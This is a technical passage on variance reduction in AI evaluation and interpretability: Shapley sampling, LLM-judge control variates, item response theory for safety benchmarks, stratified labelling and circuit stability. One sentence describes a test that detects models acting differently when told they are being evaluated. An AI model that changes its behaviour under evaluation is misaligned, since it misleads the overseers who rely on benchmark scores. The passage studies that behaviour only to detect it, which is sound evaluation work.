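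When a feature matters only in rare combinations, pairing makes little difference. Illés and Kerényi study voting games, in which a player contributes 1 when its vote is decisive and 0 otherwise. If a vote is decisive with a small probability *p*, the correlation within a pair cannot fall below −*p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 1%, even the best pairing would reduce the variance by only 1%. In another of their games, by contrast, reversing the order gives a correlation of about −0.985.

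Illés and Kerényi also used an algorithm to search for a better pairing than simple reversal. The search takes computing time away from the estimate. If the best correlation it finds is −0.5, the search is worthwhile only if it leaves at least half of the total computing time for sampling. With too little data, the search may pair each order with a near copy of itself, which has the same effect as the interchangeable features.

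Another popular estimator, KernelSHAP, draws subsets of features instead of whole orders and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Its antithetic version pairs each subset with its complement. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that the paired version gives the same Shapley values as a paired regression that also includes all two-way interactions, which explains why it too is exact when no interaction involves more than two features. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's large-sample variance, but they compare *n* pairs with *n* single subsets, so the paired version uses twice as many outputs, and pairing can still do worse when both versions use the same number.

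To calculate a valid standard error, the researcher treats each pair as one observation, averaging its two contributions, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of pairs. Treating 50 pairs as 100 independent orders would give 0.24 for player 1 instead of the correct 0.17. For the interchangeable features, where pairing increased the error, it would give 0.28 instead of 0.40, making the error bar too narrow. The correct method has half as many observations from which to estimate the spread, which illustrates the textbook chapter's warning that reducing error often makes the remaining error harder to estimate.

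### Control variates

A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and has a known average. Suppose an evaluator wants the mean of *Y* and can also measure *X*, whose true mean *μ* is known. If the sample mean of *X* comes out too low, and *X* and *Y* tend to rise and fall together, the sample mean of *Y* is probably too low as well. The corrected estimate is

*Ȳ* − *b*(*X̄* − *μ*)

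where *Ȳ* and *X̄* are the sample means. The correction is zero on average, so for any fixed coefficient *b* it introduces no bias. With *n* independent observations, the variance is

(*σ*_Y² − 2*bρσ*_X*σ*_Y + *b*²*σ*_X²)/*n*

where *ρ* is now the correlation between *X* and *Y*. This is a quadratic in *b*, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient, *b*\* = *ρσ*_Y/*σ*_X, which is also the slope of a regression of *Y* on *X*. Putting *b*\* back into the formula leaves *σ*_Y²(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*. A correlation of 0.7 therefore multiplies the variance by 0.51, about half. A correlation of 0.9 cuts it to about a fifth and 0.95 to about a tenth, but 0.3 removes only 9%.

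*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses an LLM judge's verdicts as the control variate for human verdicts. Suppose people label a random 500 of 50,000 transcripts and find 40 failures, or 8.0%. The judge flags 50 of those 500, or 10%, including 33 of the 40 failures. It flags 12% of all 50,000, so the labelled sample seems to contain too few failures and the estimate should go up. The correlation between human and judge verdicts is 0.71, and the best coefficient is 0.64. Multiplying that coefficient by the 2-point gap between the judge's two rates gives a corrected failure rate of 8.0 + 0.64 × 2, or 9.3%. The standard error falls from 1.21 percentage points to 0.86.

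The judge can be biased. If it flags too many answers, it does so in both the labelled sample and the full set, and the excess cancels. This works only if people label a random sample. If they label mainly the transcripts that look suspicious, the correction no longer averages zero.

The judge's correlation with human verdicts also depends on the failure rate. The earlier judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If 30% of answers are failures, the correlation is 0.85 and the variance falls by 72%. If only 3% are failures, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so the correlation is 0.55 and the variance falls by 30%.

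The correction increases the variance whenever *b* is more than twice *b*\* or has the wrong sign. This can happen with *b* = 1, which may seem a natural choice and amounts to adding the average gap between human and judge verdicts to the judge's overall failure rate. For this judge at a 3% failure rate, *b*\* is only 0.35, so setting *b* to 1 would raise the variance by about 70%.

Evaluators normally have to estimate *b*\* from the same sample, which introduces a bias because the estimated coefficient and *X̄* are no longer independent. The bias usually shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows, but it can matter in small samples. Estimating the coefficient on separate data avoids the bias but requires extra data.

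A control reduces error less when its mean has to be estimated. In the judge example, *μ* is the judge's average score over *N* transcripts. If the *n* labelled transcripts are a random sample of these, the control multiplies the variance by 1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*) instead of 1 − *ρ*². The difference is trivial with 50,000 transcripts, but with only 1,000 the standard error would be 1.05 points instead of 0.86. If the judge scored only the 500 labelled transcripts, the control would not reduce the error. Measuring the control also takes time or money. A control with a correlation of 0.3 is not worth having if it adds 10% to the time or money needed for each observation, because 10% more observations would reduce the error by about as much.

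*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses signals generated by the models themselves as controls. Evaluators can estimate a signal's average on each question as precisely as they like by rerunning the models. Subtracting that average gives a control that averages zero on every question, so it can reduce the noise from varying answers but not the error from sampling questions.

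In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) use the model's slopes and curvature to build a simple approximation of it around the input in question. A formula gives the approximation's Shapley values. They also estimate these values from the same random subsets they use for the model, so the errors in the two estimates are correlated. They can then use the approximation's known error to correct the model's estimate. For models without usable derivatives, such as random forests, they instead measure how the output changes over large steps.

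Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding their correction to antithetic sampling to reduce error further, but the proof about pairs implies that the correction sometimes has no effect. The version of their approximation that uses curvature contains only individual effects and two-way interactions. If a researcher pairs each order with its reverse and computes the approximation's outputs exactly, every pair gives the approximation's exact Shapley values. The approximation's sampling error is then always zero, so the correction doesn't change the estimate. The correction could still help if the outputs are themselves noisy estimates, or if the researcher uses the other version, which allows for correlated features and can contain interactions among three or more features.

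To get a standard error, the evaluator computes *Y* − *bX* for each observation, divides the variance of these values by *n* and takes the square root. If the control's mean is estimated from *N* other observations, the variance this adds, *b*²*σ*_X²/*N*, has to be included before taking the square root. The same sum applies when the labelled cases are among the *N*, provided *b* is the best coefficient. With permutation sampling, each random order is one observation. KernelSHAP fits all the subsets together, so it has no such simple observations. Goldwasser and Hooker got similar results from bootstrapping the subsets and from a regression formula, but splitting the subsets into groups and comparing the groups' estimates occasionally produced wildly wrong variances.

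## How much error these methods remove in tests

To measure how much error a sampling method removes, researchers need a case in which they know the exact answer. They can then run the method many times and average the squared differences between its estimates and that answer. This average, the mean squared error, equals the variance of the estimates if they are right on average. In that case, a method that halves the standard error cuts the mean squared error by 75%.

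### Sampled Shapley values

Decision trees are convenient for testing attribution methods because a fast algorithm computes their exact Shapley values. Mitchell and colleagues trained models made of many trees on six datasets with between 8 and 107 features. They estimated the attributions for ten rows from each, repeating every method 25 times. Following each random order with its reverse had the lowest error of the five existing methods on all six datasets, for the same amount of computation.

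Stratified sampling was one of the methods it beat. The tested version has a stratum for each position a feature can take in the order, so it needs at least 2*d*² samples for *d* features. With 107 features that is nearly 23,000, and Mitchell and colleagues left the method out for the two datasets with the most features. In *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) use stratification for a related problem, dividing the credit for a model's accuracy among its training examples. They first valued 20 images using 1,000 ordinary random orders, and across 50 repeats the estimates varied too much relative to the values to be useful for pricing data. They prove that stratifying by the number of examples already in the training set never gives a higher variance than ordinary sampling.

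Mitchell and colleagues also extended pairing to groups of 2(*d* − 1) orders, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. With few samples this did about as well as reversed pairs, and with more samples it did better on all six datasets. Their other new methods were less consistent. Two that pick each new order to be unlike the earlier ones did well with 8 or 10 features but did worse than reversed pairs with 90 or more. Another, based on evenly spaced sequences of points, did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six datasets but had the lowest estimated error on every picture in a test with an image classifier. That test split each picture into 256 tiles, and 100 orders required 25,700 runs of the classifier.

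The possible improvement over reversed pairs seems to shrink as the number of features grows. Mitchell and colleagues computed a discrepancy score, which measures how unevenly a set of orders is spread and limits how large the error can be. For 1,000 orders of ten features, the best method scored 0.013 and reversed pairs scored 0.027. For 200 features, the best method scored 0.023 and reversed pairs scored 0.027.

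Illés and Kerényi tested their search for a good pairing on eight games with 51 to 100 players, seven of which have known exact Shapley values. Each estimate was for one player and used computation equivalent to between 100,000 and 10 million random orders, including the search. They report that the variance was at least as low as with independent orders in seven of the eight games, and that in five games the error, measured by standard deviation, fell by almost 60% on average. The 60% figure matches the best of the five settings they tried for each game. The method did worse than independent orders in 18 of the 40 combinations of game and setting.

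The worst loss was in a game about the cheapest way to connect a network. The search used nearly all of a budget of 1.7 million orders and left only about 33,000 for the estimate, so the standard deviation was 3.19 times that of independent orders. With a budget of 4 million, the same search gave a ratio of 0.57. But in this game, simply reversing each order gives a correlation of about −0.985, which would reduce the ratio to 0.12 without any search.

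In two of the other successful games, a single order and its reverse give the exact answer. In one of these, a group of *s* players has value *s*², so there are only individual effects and two-way interactions. The best search result for that game still left 17% of the standard deviation. Plain reversal is therefore better to try first, and a search is worth considering only when reversal fails and the budget is very large.

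Goldwasser and Hooker could not compute exact Shapley values for their models, so they tested control variates by estimating each attribution 50 times with and without the correction and comparing the variances. This comparison measures random error but would not detect bias. As a partial check for bias, they confirmed that the corrected attributions still added up to the right total. Each estimate used 1,000 random subsets of the features. The results below are for permutation sampling with the version of the correction that allows for correlated features. The first figure is the reduction in variance for the five most important features, and the second is the reduction in ranking changes between runs.

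| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 59%, 32% | 58%, 31% | 56%, 31% |
| Bank marketing | 67%, 42% | 58%, 37% | 6%, 5% |
| Breast cancer | 92%, 68% | 92%, 65% | 22%, 11% |
| Census income | 71%, 58% | 61%, 42% | 2%, 5% |
| German credit | 85%, 64% | 84%, 61% | 24%, 17% |

An 84% reduction in variance is equivalent to taking about six times as many draws, while a 2% reduction is equivalent to taking only 2% more. The correction compares the model with a smooth approximation, so it is weak for random forests, whose output changes in steps that a smooth function follows poorly. The version that assumes independent features was also weak for neural networks, reducing variance by 25% or less on three of the five datasets. Researchers can predict the reduction from the correlation between the estimates for the model and those for the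 approximation. Goldwasser and Hooker found that these predictions closely matched the observed reductions.

### Whether the top features keep their order

Many people who use attributions care more about which features rank highest than about the exact values. For each pair of runs, Goldwasser and Hooker added up how many places each feature moved in the ranking. For a neural network on the German credit data, using 1,000 subsets, the total averaged about 60 without a control variate and about 20 with one. With roughly 20 features, that is a drop from about three places per feature to about one, so the ranking still varied considerably between runs even with the control variate.

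Ranking changes fall by roughly the same percentage as the standard error. For the neural network on the German credit data, the 84% reduction in variance in the table is a 60% reduction in standard error, and ranking changes fell by 61%. Most of the other entries follow the same pattern, so the percentage reduction in variance overstates how much more stable the rankings become.

Whether two features are ranked correctly depends on the gap between their Shapley values and the standard error of that gap. Calculating this standard error as if the two estimates had independent errors can understate it, because the contributions in every order add up to the same total, so when one feature gets too much credit, others get too little. In the three-player game from the first section, players 2 and 3 have Shapley values of 8.33 and 11.33. With ten random orders, each estimate has a standard error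 of about 1.0, which would give the gap a standard error of 1.4 if the errors were independent. The gap's actual standard error is 1.8, and player 2 is wrongly ranked above player 3 about 5% of the time.

With five random orders and their reverses, that mistake never happens. Player 3 is ahead by 0.5, 3 or 5.5 in the three possible pairs, so it is also ahead in any average of them. Antithetic sampling won't always help this much, but a researcher can compare any two features by taking the difference between their contributions in each order, or in each pair of orders, and computing the standard error of the average difference. For a claim that five particular features are the top five, the most important comparison is between the fifth and the sixth.

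### Fewer test questions

In behavioural evaluation, a good choice of questions can reduce the number an evaluator needs. Nearly every model passes some safety prompts and nearly every model fails others, so those prompts reveal little about how models differ. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the answers of many earlier test-takers to work out how informative each question is. In the version that researchers apply to language models, the probability that a model with ability *θ* passes question *j* is

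*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ* − *b*ⱼ)))

Here *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty and *a*ⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. The information from one answer is *a*ⱼ²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of passing. In an adaptive test, each new question is the most informative one at the current estimate of *θ*, which is updated after each answer.

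In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive and random question selection on eight safety benchmarks, using 192 language models. They calibrated the questions on a random 75% of the models and used the rest to test how well a short test recovered the full benchmark score. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions gave 18–34% lower error than ten random ones. The advantage narrowed to 4–21% with 25 questions. With 50, random questions did as well as adaptive ones or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

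The 97–99% saving that the paper also reports is relative to running the whole benchmark, so ten random questions would save just as much. The benefit of choosing the questions is lower error. Since error falls with the square root of the sample size, an 18–34% reduction is equivalent to adding roughly 5 to 13 random questions. That is a real benefit if each question is an expensive agent task, but a trivial one if it is a short prompt. The gain was larger for a combined score across all eight benchmarks, where random sampling needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones.

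In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured how many questions it takes to rank ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation above 0.90. Wherever that correlation was attainable, adaptive testing needed at most 20% of the questions, and on AIR-Bench 2024 it needed fewer than ten out of 5,694. These savings don't carry over to decisions that depend on a model's failure rate, because a ranking can be nearly right while the individual rates remain very uncertain.

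Neither study tests whether the savings carry over to new kinds of model. Both hold out models at random, so a held-out model often has close relatives in the calibration set. For example, 36 of the 192 models in the larger study are Qwen models, so a held-out Qwen model would typically have about 26 others in the calibration set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the same questions will stay informative for future models.

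There is reason to expect some loss, because the questions that look best in one sample of models do so partly by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. After a statistical adjustment for small samples, those questions kept only 68% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, even though both halves came from the same population. Without the adjustment, the figures were 28% and 38%.

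As models improve, old questions also become less useful. A question with a discrimination of 2 gives a hundred times less information about a model three units above its difficulty than about a model at its difficulty, because the stronger model passes it 99.8% of the time. An adaptive test can switch to harder questions only if the benchmark includes them.

A poor fit would waste questions and could also bias the score. An adaptive test infers a model's benchmark score from a pattern that earlier models followed, so the estimate could be biased for a model that fails on unusual prompts. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate for any model, whatever its pattern of failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a statistic that flags answers that do not fit a model's estimated ability. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The statistic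 flagged at least 80% of the runs in which the extra caution applied to only some prompts, but only 35% of those in which it applied to all of them. Calibrating on older models and predicting the scores of later ones would test transfer more convincingly, as would leaving whole model families out of the calibration.

### Fewer human labels

Automatic scores can reduce the number of answers that people have to grade. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes an LLM judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge scores (human minus judge) in a small random sample. This uses the judge's scores as a control variate with the coefficient fixed at 1.

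In the previous section's example of 500 labelled transcripts, the original prediction-powered inference would put the failure rate at 10%, with a standard error of 0.98 percentage points. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best coefficient from the data, which would reduce the standard error to the 0.86 points calculated in that section. Stratified prediction-powered inference divides the answers into groups, lets the coefficient differ between them, and can give some groups more labels than their share of the answers.

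These steps all use the same scores, so their benefits may overlap. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured each step's benefit separately. They took four datasets in which people had already graded every answer, hid the grades and revealed only those that a method requested. They treated the average of all the human grades as the true value. Three datasets record which of two responses people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions, with human verdicts on whether the cited evidence supports each answer. In the main tests, a method could request grades for a quarter of the answers.

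The simplest procedure sorts the answers into ten bins by automatic score, has humans label the same share of each bin, and weights each bin's average human label by the bin's size. Compared with ignoring the scores, this reduced the mean squared error by 7–38% across eight comparisons on the preference data and by 66% for one AttributedQA system. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the answers, so it came from the information in the scores rather than from the binning.

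On the preference data, a linear correction without bins reduced the mean squared error by 5–38%, nearly as much as the bins did. Adding the best fixed correction to the ten bins reduced the error by only a further 1.00–5.27% across the preference data and AttributedQA. Even that reduction could not be achieved in practice, because Liu and colleagues had to use all the human grades to find the best coefficients. When they instead estimated a coefficient for each bin from the requested grades, the mean squared error on the preference data rose by 3–9%.

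The overlap between proportional sampling and a linear correction follows from their formulas. Proportional sampling removes the variance between bins, and a linear correction removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between scores and outcomes. These shares are almost the same if the average human grade rises in a straight line with the score. Answers within a bin have similar scores, so a correction can remove little of the remaining variance. Attribution has a similar overlap, since reversed orders can leave a control variate with nothing to correct.

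Using more bins can increase the error. With 100 labels for HelpSteer3, one of the preference datasets, ten bins in each of its four task groups make 40 strata, and 30 of them get only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a lower error than ten when the scores came from the Qwen judge.

A more elaborate method can look like a clear improvement if it is compared only with uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues adapted RobustASI, a published method that uses a pilot and the judge's uncertainty to select individual answers for labelling. Their version had a lower error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but a lower error than the simple ten-bin procedure for only four.

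### Which gains add up

Score bins reduce error when the average outcome differs between bins. Unequal allocation can reduce it further by using differences in how much outcomes vary within each bin. Liu and colleagues estimated this variation from the automatic scores before requesting any human grades. The table shows some of their mean squared errors, each as a percentage of the error without score bins for the same number of labels. The last column combines unequal allocation with a fitted correction.

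| Dataset or system | Ten bins, equal shares | Ten bins, unequal allocation | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Qwen judge | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena, Mistral judge | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| AttributedQA, RTR-2 | 36% | 18% | 18% |
| AttributedQA, Post-7 | 34% | 23% | 23% |
| AttributedQA, RTR + rerank | 68% | 102% | 102% |

For RTR-2, the human verdicts did not vary in the five lowest-scoring bins, so labels were more useful in the other bins. The bins and the allocation together removed 82% of the mean squared error. For RTR + rerank, the allocation cancelled the gain from the bins. Compared with giving each bin an equal share of the labels, the allocation reduced error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, and its effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

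The largest increase in error, for a system called Post + rerank, came from an overconfident scorer. The automatic scores in the top bin were close to 1, implying almost no variation, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to five. But people rejected 23% of the answers in that bin. When Liu and colleagues made the predicted probabilities less extreme, the error fell in 20 of 27 comparisons, and when they made them more extreme, it rose in 26. An evaluator with no earlier human grades to check the scorer against is therefore safer giving each bin an equal share of the labels, as Liu and colleagues also recommend.

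All these reductions apply to a fixed list of answers. They are smaller for a claim about questions in general, because the choice of questions adds variance that no labelling design can reduce. If people grade 250 of 1,000 answers at random, the choice of the 1,000 questions accounts for a quarter of the total variance, so RTR-2's 82% reduction would fall to about 61%.

Methods that use fewer questions are also hard to combine with methods that use fewer human labels. Correcting a judge's average requires a judge score for every answer in the pool, but an adaptive test avoids collecting most of those answers. Its questions are not a random sample either, so the average gap between human and judge verdicts on them could be misleading.

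An evaluator could instead learn the allocation from a pilot. Liu and colleagues tried this on AttributedQA, using a fifth of the label budget for the pilot. For all 19 systems, the learned allocation did worse than the one based on automatic scores. Averaging the two allocations did better than using automatic scores alone for 17 of the 19, typically reducing mean squared error by about 7%. On the preference data, though, the average did better in only one of eight comparisons.

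The lower error on AttributedQA came with unreliable error bars. With the averaged allocation, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09–93.54% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 93.75–95.08% for the allocation based on scores alone. The purely learned allocation was worse, at 75.24–91.22%. Liu and colleagues traced its low coverage to intervals that were often too narrow and to bias in the estimates. Replacing each estimated variance with a reference value based on all the human grades raised coverage to 86.76–95.06%, and subtracting the bias as well raised it to 94.74–95.24%. The bias arises because the pilot results help determine how many more labels a bin gets, and therefore how much weight the pilot labels have in that bin's average.

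Lower error for most systems does not guarantee a better choice between them, because better estimates for lower-ranked systems don't help identify the best one. With 250 labels per system, the unequal allocation based on scores improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems, but the wrong system ranked first 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for equal shares. With 100 labels per system, the wrong system ranked first 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for equal shares. In comparisons between the best system and its two closest rivals, most of the extra error came from larger errors in the individual estimates.

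## Resampling experiments on patching, circuits and neuron explanations

Researchers can check sampled Shapley values against exact ones, at least in small problems. A circuit in a language model usually has no exact answer, so they repeat the analysis on redrawn or new prompts and measure how much the result changes. If it changes a lot, a single published circuit is not a precise estimate. Even a stable result may be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

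### From patching scores to a circuit

Circuit discovery usually begins with a patching score for each connection between two components, on each pair of prompts. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 32,491 connections. Scoring each one exactly takes two runs of the model per pair of prompts, so 1,000 pairs would take about 65 million runs.

Most researchers therefore approximate the score. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the difference in an activation between the two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This scores every connection with only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). The approximation is good if the output changes roughly linearly with the activation. A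 refinement, EAP-IG, allows for some curvature by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The researcher then averages each connection's scores over all the prompts and keeps the connections with the highest averages. This cut-off can turn small changes in the scores into a different circuit. Suppose two datasets give these averages:

| Connection | Average score, dataset 1 | Average score, dataset 2 |
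|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Each connection's average changes by at most 0.04 between the two datasets. But a researcher who keeps the top three connections gets A, B and C from the first dataset and A, D and E from the second. The two circuits share only one of five distinct connections, so their Jaccard index is 0.2.

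The selection procedure can amplify the change further. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the usual algorithm, which works backwards from the output and discards anything left unconnected. Losing a connection near the output can therefore also remove the connections that feed into it.

For two circuits of the same size, a Jaccard index of 0.8 means they share 89% of their connections, and 0.56 means they share 72%.

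### One hundred redrawn datasets

Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In subject-verb agreement, it has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In Greater-Than, it has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the latter.

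They first looked at the scores of individual connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the exact scores across prompts was often close to half their mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean.

Exact scores contain no sampling error, so their spread across prompts reflects real differences in how much a connection matters. That spread still limits the precision of an average over prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average has a relative standard error of 10% over 100 prompts and about 3% over 1,000. An error of 3% hardly matters for a connection far above the cut-off, but it can easily change the order of connections with similar scores.

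Averaging removes less of the error in EAP because its scores were generally lower than the exact ones, and more prompts would not correct that bias. The ranking would be unaffected if EAP shrank every score by the same proportion, but a bias that differs between connections can put the wrong connections in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues compared every pair of circuits from their 100 bootstrap resamples of each prompt dataset, then did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. It averaged 0.440 for the bootstrap resamples, 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases.

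These averages conceal large differences between the eight combinations of model and task for which the paper gives a breakdown:

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
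| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on agreement is less impressive because that circuit has only one connection. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only the one-connection circuit met this threshold, though the right threshold depends on what the circuit is for. The other circuits are also small. The Llama circuit for IOI has about seven connections, and replacing one of seven lowers the index to 0.75.

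Even the lowest figures are far above chance, because two random sets of 20 connections from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would almost never overlap.

### Why new datasets gave more stable circuits

Circuits were less stable across bootstrap resamples than across new datasets, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets. For an average, the spread across resamples should be nearly the same as the spread across new datasets of the same size. The cut-off complicates the comparison, but it applies in both cases.

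Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each new dataset is also a finite sample and so has sampling noise.

The circuit errors suggest that the two sets of data differed in some other way. On IOI, the Llama circuits from the bootstrap disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while those from new datasets disagreed on 15%. Redrawing the same prompts should not raise the average error that much. The original and new datasets may have contained different kinds of prompts, or the original ones may have been smaller, but the paper does not give their sizes. A difference in size could also explain Llama's results on Greater-Than, where the circuit errors were similar but the overlap was 0.42 for the bootstrap and 0.74 for new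 datasets. On agreement, where the errors were nearly equal, the gap in overlap was much smaller.

The paraphrasing average is not directly comparable with the other two, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five combinations that all three procedures cover, the mean Jaccard index was 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The corresponding circuit errors were 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, so the apparent advantage of paraphrases over new datasets in circuit error came mostly from leaving out a task on which the Llama circuits did badly.

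The 0.561 figure is therefore good evidence that these circuits depended heavily on the prompts in the original datasets, but weaker evidence of how much a circuit would change on a newly generated dataset. Drawing bootstrap datasets and new datasets of equal size from the same prompt generator would show how large that change is.

### Changing the method instead of the data

Sampling variance measures how much a result changes when the data change but the method stays the same. Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and tried seven versions of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama model. They compared each of the seven circuits with their median circuit.

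On Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 connections and came from a version that replaces each activation with its average over the dataset. Using the activation from the other prompt instead gave a circuit of 16 connections. Its Jaccard index with the median circuit was 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 were among the original 28. When the researchers also combined scores by their median instead of their sum, the circuit shrank to ten connections, only three of which were in the median circuit, and the index fell to 0.086.

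A low Jaccard index can also result from a difference in circuit size. On IOI, one version of the method found 448 connections in the base Llama model, whereas the median circuit had seven. Their index was only 0.016, but this equals 7/448, so the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Reporting the sizes along with the index lets readers see this.

Circuit error was of little use for choosing the best version. Six of the seven circuits for Greater-Than had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, including the one that shared only three connections with the median circuit.

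In a larger comparison, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. About half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 were in at least 30%, and the most common was in 91.5%. The method therefore identifies a small part of the model fairly consistently, with a stable core and many connections that appear in only a small share of the circuits.

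None of this disagreement is sampling error, so adding prompts would not remove it. Some settings also change the estimand. In another experiment, the researchers created the second prompt of each pair by adding random noise to the first, and the circuit depended on the amount of noise. Adding a little noise and adding a lot are different interventions, and a component may matter for one and not the other. A confidence interval cannot account for such choices. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how the circuit changes across reasonable settings as well as across bootstrap datasets.

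### How much of the instability is real

Part of the instability comes from the scoring method, and a better method can reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which divides the path between the two prompts into steps and multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step. It then adds up the products to get the conductance.

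Suppose activation A changes from 0 to 1, with 90% of the change in the first half of the path. The gradient is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. CEAP correctly computes A's contribution as 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 1, by the average gradient, 1, and gets 1.0. If activation B also changes from 0 to 1, but with a constant gradient of 1.2, both methods give it 1.2. EAP-IG therefore ranks B above A even though A has the larger effect.

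Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gets this order right when the output is a sum of separate branches, whereas the EAP-IG score sometimes gets it wrong. The proof covers the ranking on a given pair of prompts, so it does not guarantee that circuits will vary less between samples. They tested this on four models and the same three tasks, drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts per task from a set of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped more between samples than those found with EAP-IG, or about as much, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Four samples give only six pairs, and each sample is in three of them, so the spread across pairs is a rough guide to the precision of the comparison.

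Other differences between circuits come from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the IOI task and in a second model.

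An average over templates mixes these circuits. Suppose half of the prompts follow one template and half another, and a connection scores 1.0 on the first and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, but whether it makes the cut-off depends on the mix of templates. In a bootstrap of 100 such prompts, the share that follow the first template has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which alone gives the average a standard deviation of about 0.05. Stratified sampling removes this error by fixing the number of prompts per template, but the two circuits still differ, so a single circuit for the whole task would describe neither template well.

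This seems to conflict with the overlap of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found between circuits from paraphrased datasets. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, for which Wu and colleagues show two separate groups. Averaging over many prompts may also hide differences that are obvious when each prompt has its own circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since there is no limit to the number of possible templates. In one case, a circuit taken from one prompt was meant to make plural verbs more likely, but it made singular verbs more likely on another prompt. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an unlimited number of templates could share a small number of circuits, and the agreement example had only two groups. Their results do show that a circuit can't be assumed to apply to untested templates. Training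 models to use fewer non-zero weights did not clearly solve the problem. It increased the overlap between circuits for different templates, but also between circuits for different tasks.

Some apparent instability comes from the way researchers measure a circuit's quality. Wu and colleagues define a circuit's unfaithfulness on a pair of prompts as

|1 − *Q*_circuit/*Q*_model|

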